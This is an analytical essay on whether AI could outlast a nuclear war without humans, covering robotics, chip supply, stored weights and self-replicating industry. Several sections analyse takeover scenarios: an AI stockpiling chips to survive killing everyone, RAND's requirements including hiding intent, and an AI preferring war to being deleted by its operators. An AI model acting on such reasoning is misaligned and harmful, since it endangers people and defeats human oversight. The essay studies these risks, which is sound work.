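Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick up fragile objects, which takes exactly the right amount of force. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, says the human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways a joint can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but those sensors don't withstand heavy use. No robot hand yet combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

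But a robot may not need a human hand. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that the startup Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. The redesign would have to happen before the war, while people were still around to do it.

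­Lee's other worry is upkeep, which covers a robot's durability, its energy use and the cost of repairs.

People can work for decades and heal from minor injuries, whereas a robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee gives the example of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most cities still don't have the robots, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

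### How many robots would it take?

Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable ones. When Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year, Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it has started.

The table extrapolates from 60,000 humanoids in 2026, a forecast by the research firm Smart Analytics Global in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The slowest row follows the firm's forecast of 500,000 a year by 2030.

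| Growth in yearly production | Made in 2030 | Total ever made passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, as in 2022–2025 | 15 million | 2032 |
| Doubles every year | 960,000 | 2036 |
| Grows about 70 percent a year | 500,000 | 2039 |

Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the six-month trend, because it starts from tiny numbers and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Among the parts that could run short, they found the tightest limit on precision reducers, the gear units that trade a motor's speed for force at each joint. The world's current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

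Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Robots that built other robots could speed it up later.

So the number of robots may not be what mainly separates the two forecasts. Even the slowest row reaches 100 million well within Lee's 50 years. Durability matters more, and it matters most after the people are gone. While production doubles every year, about half of all robots are less than a year old, which hides how quickly they wear out. A fleet that has stopped growing has to replace itself:

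robots needed per year = size of fleet ÷ average working life

To keep the number of robots steady at 100 million, their factories would have to make 10 million a year if each robot lasted ten years, or 50 million a year if each lasted two.

Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. Nothing like it exists now, so there is little to measure, and the possibility makes any forecast more uncertain.

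### Skills nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pass on by working together and seldom write down.

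Cotra has two answers. Companies might train AI systems on these tasks, because chip production limits the growth of AI and automating it would be profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. In the later post, Cotra expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over production. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's robots need.

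Lee is less sure that automating a fab would be so profitable. He expects that machines already do most of the routine work, and that people are there because someone has to know how to fix the equipment when it breaks in the middle of the night.

Learning by trial and error also takes time, and chips would fail while the AI learned. If half of them failed every seven years or so, an AI that needed 20 years to restart a fab would have lost most of its computing power by then. Its failed attempts would also use up chemicals and spare parts. Cotra's first answer is therefore safer for an AI facing a war, because the AI could immediately use skills it had already practiced.

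The problem extends well beyond fabs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many suppliers far up the supply chain have much less reason than a chipmaker to train AI on their work. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad body of training.

### AI directing human workers

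An AI could get by with much less robotics if people did the physical work. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI that has all the technical knowledge telling them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of humans for the odd jobs. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more likely, because the odd jobs are scattered around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that the robot can't. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people.

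Many people might survive a great-power war, but they would be hungry and cut off from one another, and most would have more urgent work than mining quartz for chipmaking. An AI could offer something in return for their help, such as medical advice or help with restarting a local power plant. That might persuade a town to keep one rack of servers running, but it would not reopen a supply chain that crosses several continents.

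### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report with the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China. By comparison, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026) counts over five million industrial robots in use, most of them far more specialized than humanoids.

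Chinese companies made about 97 percent of the humanoid robots. A war between China and the United States could cut off or destroy nearly the whole supply.

American companies are only starting to make and deploy humanoid robots. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics has contracts to supply 1,000 of its newest robots at $100,000 each per year. The materials alone for each robot of the previous model cost $125,000. Agility's Oregon factory is designed to make 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its output at about 150 to 500 and its planned staff at 500 people. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

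There is little public data on how often humanoid robots fail. In one of the more useful tests, the Chinese company AGIBOT put six of them on a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports that four finished. One couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock shelves. In the same week, Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts in a factory for eight hours and reported no malfunctions, but it wouldn't say how many parts they sorted.

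The six robots in the store handled 1,730 tasks between them that day and had about one shift-ending failure for every 865 tasks. That is close to 99.9 percent reliability, not counting smaller mistakes. Each robot did nearly 300 tasks in the day, so at that rate it would need rescuing about every three days.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a rule of thumb that robot technology takes at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine in that percentage. If AGIBOT's robots took another ten years to reach 99.99 percent, each would still get stuck about once a month. The rule is about past robots, and better AI could well speed up progress.

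Robots could also rescue each other. A second robot could empty the bin that stopped the first. But robots that run the same software tend to have the same blind spots, so an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the most advanced systems as able to do complex tasks they have seen before but very likely to fail at anything outside their training. Repairs after a war would mostly be unfamiliar tasks. One early sign of progress comes from Physical Intelligence, whose model almost managed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer without any training for that job.

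### Machines that maintain machines

Data centers are much easier for robots to work in than a bombed city, because their floors are flat and their equipment is standardized. Meta is testing several kinds of robot on maintenance. According to tbreak, which relays reporting by WIRED, two-armed robots have been working on cables at a site in Iowa since June 2025. Meta is also evaluating a robot arm that switches servers off and on. At the Prometheus campus in Ohio, it is testing machines that pull components out and push them back in.

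These robots are slower than technicians. Some struggle with cables on the floor, and people have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. A robot that checks for failures can't tell a red indicator light from a green one. But tbreak cites one worker's guess that a robot good at swapping cables might take over up to 80 percent of certain workloads.

Simple repairs would fix many faults. In the year-long test of second-hand GPUs by Cao and colleagues, resets fixed 50 of 58 incidents, and the other eight required new parts. Companies are also building repair robots and changing equipment to suit them. Microsoft has built basic robots that clean and reseat the plugs on fiber-optic links and replace the fibers, and its researchers want cloud software to direct such repairs on its own. SoftBank has designed a server rack without cables so that robots can swap faulty servers, according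 to Robotics & Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers*.

A data center that needs no staff for weeks at a time therefore seems possible within a few years. It would still need deliveries of spare parts and a power supply that somebody else maintained.

Progress elsewhere in the chain is harder to measure. Fabs already move wafers between machines automatically, and driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines, but people repair the machines in both. Machines are even further from replacing people on power grids. A humanoid robot demonstrated how to inspect a power facility at a robot conference in Beijing in August, but more than 14,000 people worked under fire last winter to repair Ukraine's power infrastructure. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and record which jobs humans still do, but nobody seems to have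 published one.

The evidence from 2026 fits Lee's view that automation spreads through specialized machines that take over most of a job and leave the rest to people. It doesn't show when machines will take over the rest too. Cotra's forecast depends on AI that is much better at learning than today's, so slow progress by today's robots is only weak evidence against it.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

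The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replies that the AI might lose such a conflict too. If it killed everyone in a society like today's, the power plants would soon stop. Heninger estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, and nobody would be left who knew how to make more.

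A very capable AI might be able to work out how to do all of this itself, but Heninger argues that it couldn't be confident without testing its skills, and that killing everyone before doing so would mean risking its whole future. People would probably notice the tests, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than an intention. The AI might instead persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but there are a great many of them, spread around the world.

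A commenter on the post objected that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The commenter agreed that the AI would need people for at least some time, but said Heninger had overlooked obvious partial remedies.

An AI could stockpile chips and parts, shut down nearly all its copies, and keep most of its equipment in storage. The chips might then last for decades. A few robots and their spares could do the maintenance in a building designed for them. The AI would not need a fab until its stores ran low, and it could spend the time until then learning.

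This weakens Heninger's argument considerably, at least for an AI with years to prepare. But the stockpile would have to include everything from pump seals to robot joints, and one forgotten part could make the plan fail. Preparations on that scale might also attract attention, although they would look much like the precautions a government might take to keep its own AI running through a war. In a war that nobody had planned, an AI would have only the parts its owners had happened to store.

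### RAND's extinction study

In 2025 the research organization RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone on purpose. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed. It then tried to disprove this by examining whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change.

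The team thought nuclear weapons were unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. It considered engineered diseases and extremely powerful greenhouse gases more plausible threats. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

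The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and "survive and operate without human maintainers", in the words of The Sociable's summary. It would have to keep working after society collapsed to hunt down the isolated survivors.

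Heninger thinks an AI with long-term goals wouldn't want to kill everyone before it could maintain itself without people. According to RAND's analysis, an AI that tried to do so before then would fail.

The study also shows that a war might affect people and AI systems unequally. A few thousand people with food and shelter could carry on the human species. Cotra guesses that the AI systems of 2026 need tens of millions of people, and the industry they work in, to keep running. A nuclear war now could therefore end AI without ending humanity, and ending both would require something deadlier than the war.

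### Would dependence keep an AI out of a war?

An AI system that takes part in a war, whether for a state or for its own goals, would share many of its makers' reasons to avoid war. A war that destroyed the power grid and chip factories would probably destroy the AI too. But the AI would have a reason for restraint only if it valued its future, understood how much it depends on people, and could influence whether the war happens.

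Many AI systems may not value their future. Heninger accepts that the argument fails for an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That is less reassuring in a war between states, because a system with no goals of its own could still escalate if its operators told it to win. The models in Payne's simulated crises often escalated even though they had nothing of their own at stake.

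An AI that valued its future would compare its chances of surviving in war and in peace. If it expected a 90 percent chance of surviving in peacetime, it would prefer war only if war offered better odds. If it expected its operators to delete it next month, a war that gave it a 5 percent chance of survival could seem better. The comparison would also depend on what the AI counted as its future. An AI that cared only about its goals might accept being replaced by a successor that pursued them.

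An AI could also misjudge the danger by overrating repair skills it had never tested, or by believing that a war would stay limited and that copies in neutral countries would be safe. It might be right about the limited war and the safe copies. Dependence on people is a reason to avoid a war that ruins industry everywhere, but a much weaker reason to avoid one that spares a few well-equipped countries. This dependence also doesn't stop an AI from seeking power by other means. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still relying on humans for physical work.

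Even a well-informed and cautious AI might be unable to prevent a war. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could ignore an AI adviser's warning. Restraint by one side is also not enough, because the other side can attack first.

Any restraint an AI shows because it needs people would weaken as robots improved. An AI that expected to be self-sufficient in a few years would have a strong reason to delay any war until then. A government that feared such an AI would have a reason to attack sooner, while the AI still needed people.

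## Which AI systems could outlast the war, and could any of them expand?

As long as AI systems still need people, the ones most likely to outlast a war are those in countries that keep their people and electricity. Others could keep running for months or years, and a good archive could preserve a model's weights for centuries. But no AI system could expand after a full nuclear exchange today, because none could replace its own chips.

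The table compares five possibilities after a full exchange of strikes on cities and industry, with rough guesses in the last column. It leaves out orbital data centers, which need ground stations and might fail within weeks of a nuclear burst in space.

| System | Power | Chips | Upkeep | Access to industry | Might last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center in a country outside the war | National grid | Hundreds to many thousands | Local technicians | Some, but no advanced fab | Decades |
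| Hardened military system | Own generators | A few racks | Crew on site | Mostly ruined | Months, or longer with new supplies |
| Remote site with its own power | Small dam or gas well | One rack or a few | A few people or robots | None | Years to decades |
| Open model on a laptop or small server | Solar panel or small generator | One to eight | The owner | Spare parts from other computers | Years to decades |
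| Weights in storage | None | None | Someone to make new copies | None, until someone wants to run them | Years to centuries |

Military systems are the best protected against the attack itself. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could withstand a global catastrophe, lists six governments that have protected some systems against electromagnetic pulse: the United States, Britain, Russia, China, South Korea and Taiwan. But nobody has done this on a large scale. Military systems also belong to likely participants in a war, so an enemy might target them directly. Their crews would probably have priority for any remaining fuel, but they couldn't replace parts once the factories that made them were gone.

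### Models that fit on small machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) gives the memory that two capable open-weight models need if each weight takes up half a byte. GLM-5.3-Flash needs 176 gibibytes (about 189 gigabytes) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 475 (about 510 gigabytes). An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three could hold the first model and seven the second. Long tasks take more memory, because a record of the text so far also has to be stored.

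Much cheaper machines can also run such models, although slowly. Many open models are now *mixtures of experts*, in which most of the network is split into separate parts ("experts") and only a few of them work on any one word. The others can be kept in slower memory. *Ostinato* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a workstation with four consumer graphics cards. The experts take up 147 gigabytes and the cards have room for only about 75, so the rest goes into the computer's ordinary memory. Strata, a program released in September, needs only one consumer card. It reads whatever doesn't fit in memory from a solid-state drive, according to *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026).

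The smallest example is a laptop. Jo (2026), in *Rotary GPU*, ran a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion weights on one that had only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The slowest memory that the model uses for most words limits its speed:

tokens per second ≤ bytes the memory delivers per second ÷ bytes the model reads per token

This model uses about 3 billion weights for each token, or 1.5 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Ordinary memory at 60 gigabytes a second would allow at most 40 tokens a second. A solid-state drive at 5 gigabytes a second would allow about three tokens a second, which is slow but still useful for something like instructions on setting a broken bone.

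A laptop like this draws around 100 watts, a thousandth of what an AI rack uses, so a solar panel and a battery could run it. Millions of people in nearly every country own comparable machines, and no plausible war would destroy them all. But only those with a model already downloaded could serve as AI systems. These laptops would also wear out, and a model running on one could not build a replacement.

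### How long stored weights would last

Model weights stored offline need no power, but how long they last varies widely between storage media. Engineers extrapolated the longest figures in the table from tests that age samples quickly with heat, because none of these media has existed for centuries.

| Medium | Approximate life in storage | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | One to several years without power | An ordinary computer |
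| Hard disk | Perhaps 10 years | An ordinary computer |
| Magnetic tape | 15–30 years if cool and dry | A tape drive of the right generation |
| Archival optical disc | Decades, and up to 1,000 years by makers' claims | A suitable disc drive |
| Archival film | 500–1,000 years, by makers' estimates | A scanner and decoding software |
| Glass written by laser | More than 10,000 years, by Microsoft's estimate | A special microscope |

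The industry standard requires a worn-out consumer solid-state drive to keep its data for only one year without power, so the drives most people use are among the worst for long storage without power. Tape lasts much longer, but each generation of tape drive reads only one or two generations of tape, so even a well-preserved cartridge would be useless to someone with the wrong drive.

Archiving an open model for centuries would be easy. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on 186 reels of film in a mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. At that density, the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would fit on five reels. Survivors with working computers could also preserve the weights indefinitely by copying them to a new drive every few years.

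Open models also have an advantage over the most advanced private ones, because thousands of people hold copies. If each of 100 independent copies had only a 5 percent chance of lasting 20 years, the chance that at least one would last would be over 99 percent. Companies encrypt their private weights and limit who can reach them, so a drive holding one of these models might survive intact but be unreadable because everyone with the key had died.

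### Which countries could keep food and industry going?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states is in the southern hemisphere, and a nuclear winter would probably be milder there because its larger oceans hold heat. Even in the worst famine that Xia and colleagues modeled, nearly 3 billion people would have enough to eat two years after the war, based on the figures in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

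In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn and colleagues drew on 152 documents and counted how often each country came up as resilient, either by name or because it had features that the research links to resilience. Australia came up most often. It is remote, produces far more food than it needs, has several climate zones, and has its own coal, gas and heavy industry. New Zealand, Switzerland, Japan and Argentina also came up often. For a collapse of infrastructure, the review favors Australia and New Zealand, and also suggests Switzerland and Uruguay, partly because of their hydropower. The review calls its choice of countries illustrative, not a definitive ranking, and it counted a feature even if only one paper mentioned it once.

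*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) identifies only five island nations that could still produce at least 2,200 calories of food per person per day in a severe nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia would still produce about 9,500 calories per person per day, enough to feed 85 million people beyond its own population, and New Zealand about 4,000, according to early figures that Boyd and Wilson later revised slightly. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites modeled crop losses of 8 to 61 percent for New Zealand, which normally produces more than four times the food its people need.

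Keeping machines running would be harder than feeding people. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. It also imports valves, lubricating oil, tire rubber and chips, and companies often fly in foreign experts to repair essential equipment. Boyd and Wilson therefore disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology after a nuclear war. They think a country cut off from trade could fall back to something like 18th-century farming.

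Australia has more industry, but Jehn and colleagues say it too would need continued trade. They cite an estimate that Japan lost around 30 percent of its industrial capacity in the Second World War but about 80 percent of its production, so output can fall much further than the physical damage suggests. Australia is also an American ally and hosts the intelligence base at Pine Gap, so it might not stay out of the war. Brazil and Argentina are less likely targets, but the review points to their high inequality and history of political instability.

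These problems would threaten a data center too, but much more slowly than bombs or a dead grid. If a southern country that kept its electricity had only 1% of the roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents outside the United States and China, it would have 17,000, enough to run about 2,000 copies of a model that needs eight. The country would have good reasons to keep some of them running, because a model that knew how to repair a pump or make a substitute for an imported chemical could partly replace the foreign experts who no longer came.

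A data center in Sydney or São Paulo may belong to an American company and depend on passwords, licenses or control systems in the United States. Boyd and Wilson note that some major New Zealand banks keep important data on overseas computers. Local engineers might need weeks to regain control of such a data center. They might never unlock a private model, but they could load an open one.

AI could therefore survive a full nuclear exchange fairly easily if some well-equipped country stayed out of it and didn't collapse. People there would keep the AI running, as they would a hospital or a water company.

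### Would the attackers have to aim at AI?

Some people in online debates about AI risk argue that an ordinary nuclear war wouldn't stop AI. If several developed countries survived, they might even develop it faster, as a weapon or as protection. These debaters argue that only a war that deliberately targeted chip factories, data centers, power supplies and the wider economy could halt AI.

This seems right about existing computers, which are too scattered for anyone to destroy without a deliberate worldwide campaign. Chip production is far more concentrated, so a war over Taiwan could stop most of it even if both sides wanted the fabs intact. A war that nobody aimed at AI could therefore leave many AI systems running with no way to replace their hardware.

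Some chipmaking capacity would survive. Singapore, for example, has several fabs that make less advanced chips. They use imported wafers, chemicals and machines, so they would soon shut down if trade stopped. But their engineers would still be alive, and a neutral country would have a much better start with their experience than with textbooks alone.

### How much time is there to restart production?

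Whether an AI system expands depends on two rates. Let *b* be the number of new chips it gets each year as a share of its stock, and *d* the share it loses. The stock then changes by:

yearly growth rate = b − d

If *b* is larger than *d*, the stock grows. If production has stopped, *b* is zero and the stock shrinks at rate *d*. An AI that hopes to direct a restart has to do so before its stock falls from its starting size, N₀, to the smallest number that can do the job, Nₘᵢₙ. The time available is:

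restart window = ln(N₀ ÷ Nₘᵢₙ) ÷ d

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and needs 1,000 to run the systems that design equipment and direct the work. At a continuous loss rate of 10 percent a year, it would have enough chips for about 46 years, and at 30 percent, for about 15 years. If the rate is 10 percent for the first ten years and then rises to 30 percent as the chips wear out, it would have enough for about 22 years.

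Making chips last longer helps more than starting with more of them. At a 10 percent loss rate, starting with a million chips instead of 100,000 adds 23 years, whereas halving the loss rate adds 46. Better software also helps by reducing the number of chips needed for the work. Each halving of that number adds about seven years at a 10 percent loss rate, or a little over two at 30 percent.

If Lee is right, restarting the chip industry without its workers could take decades, which is about as long as these windows last. An AI that had to learn the work in a ruined economy could easily run out of time.

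It would need very few chips. Replacing a 10 percent yearly loss from a stock of 1,000 takes only 100 chips a year. One standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so even with many defects, a handful of wafers would be enough. But a fab needs almost the same range of machines, gases and skills to make five advanced wafers as to make thousands, including a complete lithography machine even if survivors need only a hundredth of its output.

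They could settle for simpler chips. A typical desktop processor of the late 1990s did roughly a billion calculations a second, about a millionth of what an H100 can do at low precision. A modern design made with an old production process would do considerably better. Such chips could control robots and power plants, leaving the advanced ones to run the AI.

### Closure

Engineers who study self-copying machines use the word *closure* for how much of itself an industry can make. The best-known analysis of closure is in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study. The report proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil.

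The study's basic test is to imagine taking the factory apart and ask whether it could make every piece. If it couldn't, it can't fully copy itself. It also has to supply enough energy to do the work (energy closure) and control every step (information closure). *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that a fully closed factory has to make all the tools that make its parts.

Closing one gap tends to open others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a grinding machine, and that machine has parts of its own. The NASA team showed that what matters is how many new parts each part adds to the list. If the average is *r*, the full list is finite only when *r* is less than one:

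full list = original list × 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The list doubles when *r* is 0.5, grows tenfold at 0.9, and grows a hundredfold at 0.99. The argument shows that a complete machine economy is possible, since human industry already makes its own machines, but it doesn't show how small one could be. NASA left that question open.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. NASA's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

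The last few percent were hard to supply even for raw materials. One factory design used only 18 chemical elements, and getting all of them took 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. A design with the 84 elements that American industry used would have needed 2,984 kilograms. Both designs could get more than 90 percent of their material from 14 kilograms of soil or less. Materials would be easier to find on Earth, which has rich ores and, after a war, a great deal of scrap, but the parts would be just as difficult to make.

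A growing industry that can't make all its own parts can't rely for long on a stockpile of the missing ones, called vitamin parts, because it uses them up faster each year. Suppose a 100-ton factory starts with 50 tons of parts that it can't make, and the number of factories doubles every year.

| Closure by weight | Imported parts per new factory | New factories the stock allows | Growth stops after |
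|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 tons | 10 | 3.5 years |
| 99% | 1 ton | 50 | 5.7 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1 ton | 500 | 9.0 years |

Going from 95 to 99.9 percent makes the stock go 50 times as far but adds less than six years of growth. The real result would be worse, because old factories would need replacement parts too.

Measuring closure by weight also obscures which parts are hard to make. The AI chips in a rack weigh a few kilograms, while the whole rack weighs well over a ton. An industry that made every frame, pipe, cable and pump could therefore reach more than 99 percent closure and still be unable to make the chips, which matter most. But light parts are also easy to stockpile, so a warehouse of chips could support a lot of growth before it ran out.

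*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the NASA team's three-stage plan for self-replicating robots. The robots would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made sections such as circuit boards and joints, then from smaller components, including individual chips and gears. They would build the machines that make the parts only in the last stage, so they would have needed chips made by others for the first two. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

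### How fast could an automated industry grow?

Closed industries could grow very fast. Freitas and Merkle report a 1979 NASA workshop's estimate that a 100-ton factory on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, but less than 20 years if it copied itself.

A recent estimate for Earth gives a similar pace. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with companion tables of the equipment each industry uses. If AI and robots did all the work, and the economy put all its output into building more machines, production could double about once a year. Construction delays would make the doubling time somewhat longer, but still well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months.

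Binder's calculation starts from a complete economy, with steelworks, power plants and every supplier in place. Even so, in Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, because few robots exist at first and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity takes about four years. The tables also describe the United States in 2017, which bought its lithography machines from the Netherlands and many of its chips from Asia. They are good evidence of how fast a whole industrial economy could copy itself, but they don't show that a surviving fragment could do the same.

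Binder also considers what happens if machines can't do one task in 20. Production could still grow twentyfold, because people would leave the other 19 tasks to machines and do the missing one. This reasoning works in peacetime, but if the people are dead, nobody can do the missing task, and that can hold output at zero. A country with millions of survivors would be between these extremes, and much closer to twentyfold growth if its workers had the right skills.

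Past emergencies suggest that survivors could rebuild some industries in a few years. Denain and Rivière give the example of synthetic rubber, an industry the United States built from almost nothing in four years during the Second World War. They also point out that precision gears for robots are made to tolerances of micrometers and don't require clean rooms. An industrial country like Australia could plausibly learn to make them. But the most advanced chips require nanometer precision, a thousand times finer, and a supply chain that no country has ever had entirely within its borders.

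### A dam, a server hall and 36 robots

An AI system or a government could prepare a remote, uninhabited site for a war. At one such site, 12 cubic meters of water a second would fall 20 meters through a turbine and produce about 2 megawatts. Ten server racks with 72 GPUs each would use 1.2 megawatts at full load, including cooling, which would leave plenty for a workshop and 36 humanoid robots.

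Chip failures would threaten the AI less than its other problems. If it ran one rack and stored the other nine, the spares could keep that rack full for about 64 years, assuming that 10 percent of running GPUs and 1 percent of stored ones failed each year. If 30 percent of running GPUs failed each year, the spares would last about 26 years.

The robots would wear out sooner. If four worked at a time and each lasted two years, the 36 would last 18 years. They would probably last less than that, because their batteries would age in storage.

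With today's robots, the site might not last a month. At the failure rate in AGIBOT's store test, four robots would together need rescuing more than once a day, and a riverbank is a much harder place to work than a shop. Eventually a storm would push branches and leaves against the screen that protects the turbine, and a robot would have to clear them from wet concrete in bad weather. If the robot failed, the turbine would stop and the servers that control the robots would lose power. Every robot would then stop, and nobody would be there to restart anything.

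A better design could avoid that problem with a small backup generator that starts automatically and a simple controller in each robot. The site would also need robots that could work outdoors for months and repair one another, and spares for every part that wears out, including turbine bearings, pump seals, fans and transformers. With all this, it might keep running for 10 or 20 years.

To last longer, the site would need a workshop that could melt scrap, cut metal and wind motors. The workshop might make most of the site's equipment by weight, but it couldn't make sensors, power transistors or processors, so the robots would have to salvage them. The site could even grow for a while if the robots salvaged chips from abandoned data centers, since every undamaged chip they brought back would count toward *b*. But this would only move existing chips, and the world's total would keep falling.

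A few hundred people living nearby would help more than any of these improvements. They could clear the screen, fix the robots and fetch supplies in return for electricity and advice, but they couldn't build an advanced chip factory either.

The site could expand permanently only if someone found a way to make useful chips with a few simple machines. Japan's national industrial research institute, AIST, has taken a step in that direction with its "minimal fab", whose machines are about 30 centimeters wide and process half-inch wafers without a clean room. However, its circuits have features around a micrometer across, similar to those of the 1980s, and ordinary industry supplies the machines and blank wafers. An AI that could build such machines itself, and then improve them faster than its old chips failed, could eventually expand.

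## Could such wars explain why no alien civilizations are seen?

Wars that destroyed both AI and its makers could explain why a few alien civilizations never spread. They are a poor explanation if the galaxy has produced millions of civilizations, because almost all of them would have had to end without leaving an AI able to expand.

### Garrett's proposal

Michael Garrett is an astronomer at the University of Manchester who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early in its technical history. Before that AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may use it in a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and the AI.

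A civilization with settlements on several planets might survive this, but Garrett thinks the settlements usually come too late. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harsh environment of space. AI could surpass humans within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth might take many decades or centuries. Garrett therefore estimates that a technical civilization typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

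To find how many civilizations would exist at the same time, Garrett uses the Drake equation:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy sending radio signals. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the shares of planets on which life, then intelligence, then an advanced technical civilization appears. L is the number of years a civilization sends radio signals.

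Astronomers know the first three terms fairly well, and they multiply to about 0.1 a year. Nobody knows the next three. Garrett sets their product at 0.1 too, a value that astronomers often assume but that he calls highly optimistic, since biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude smaller. The result is:

N ≈ 0.01 × L

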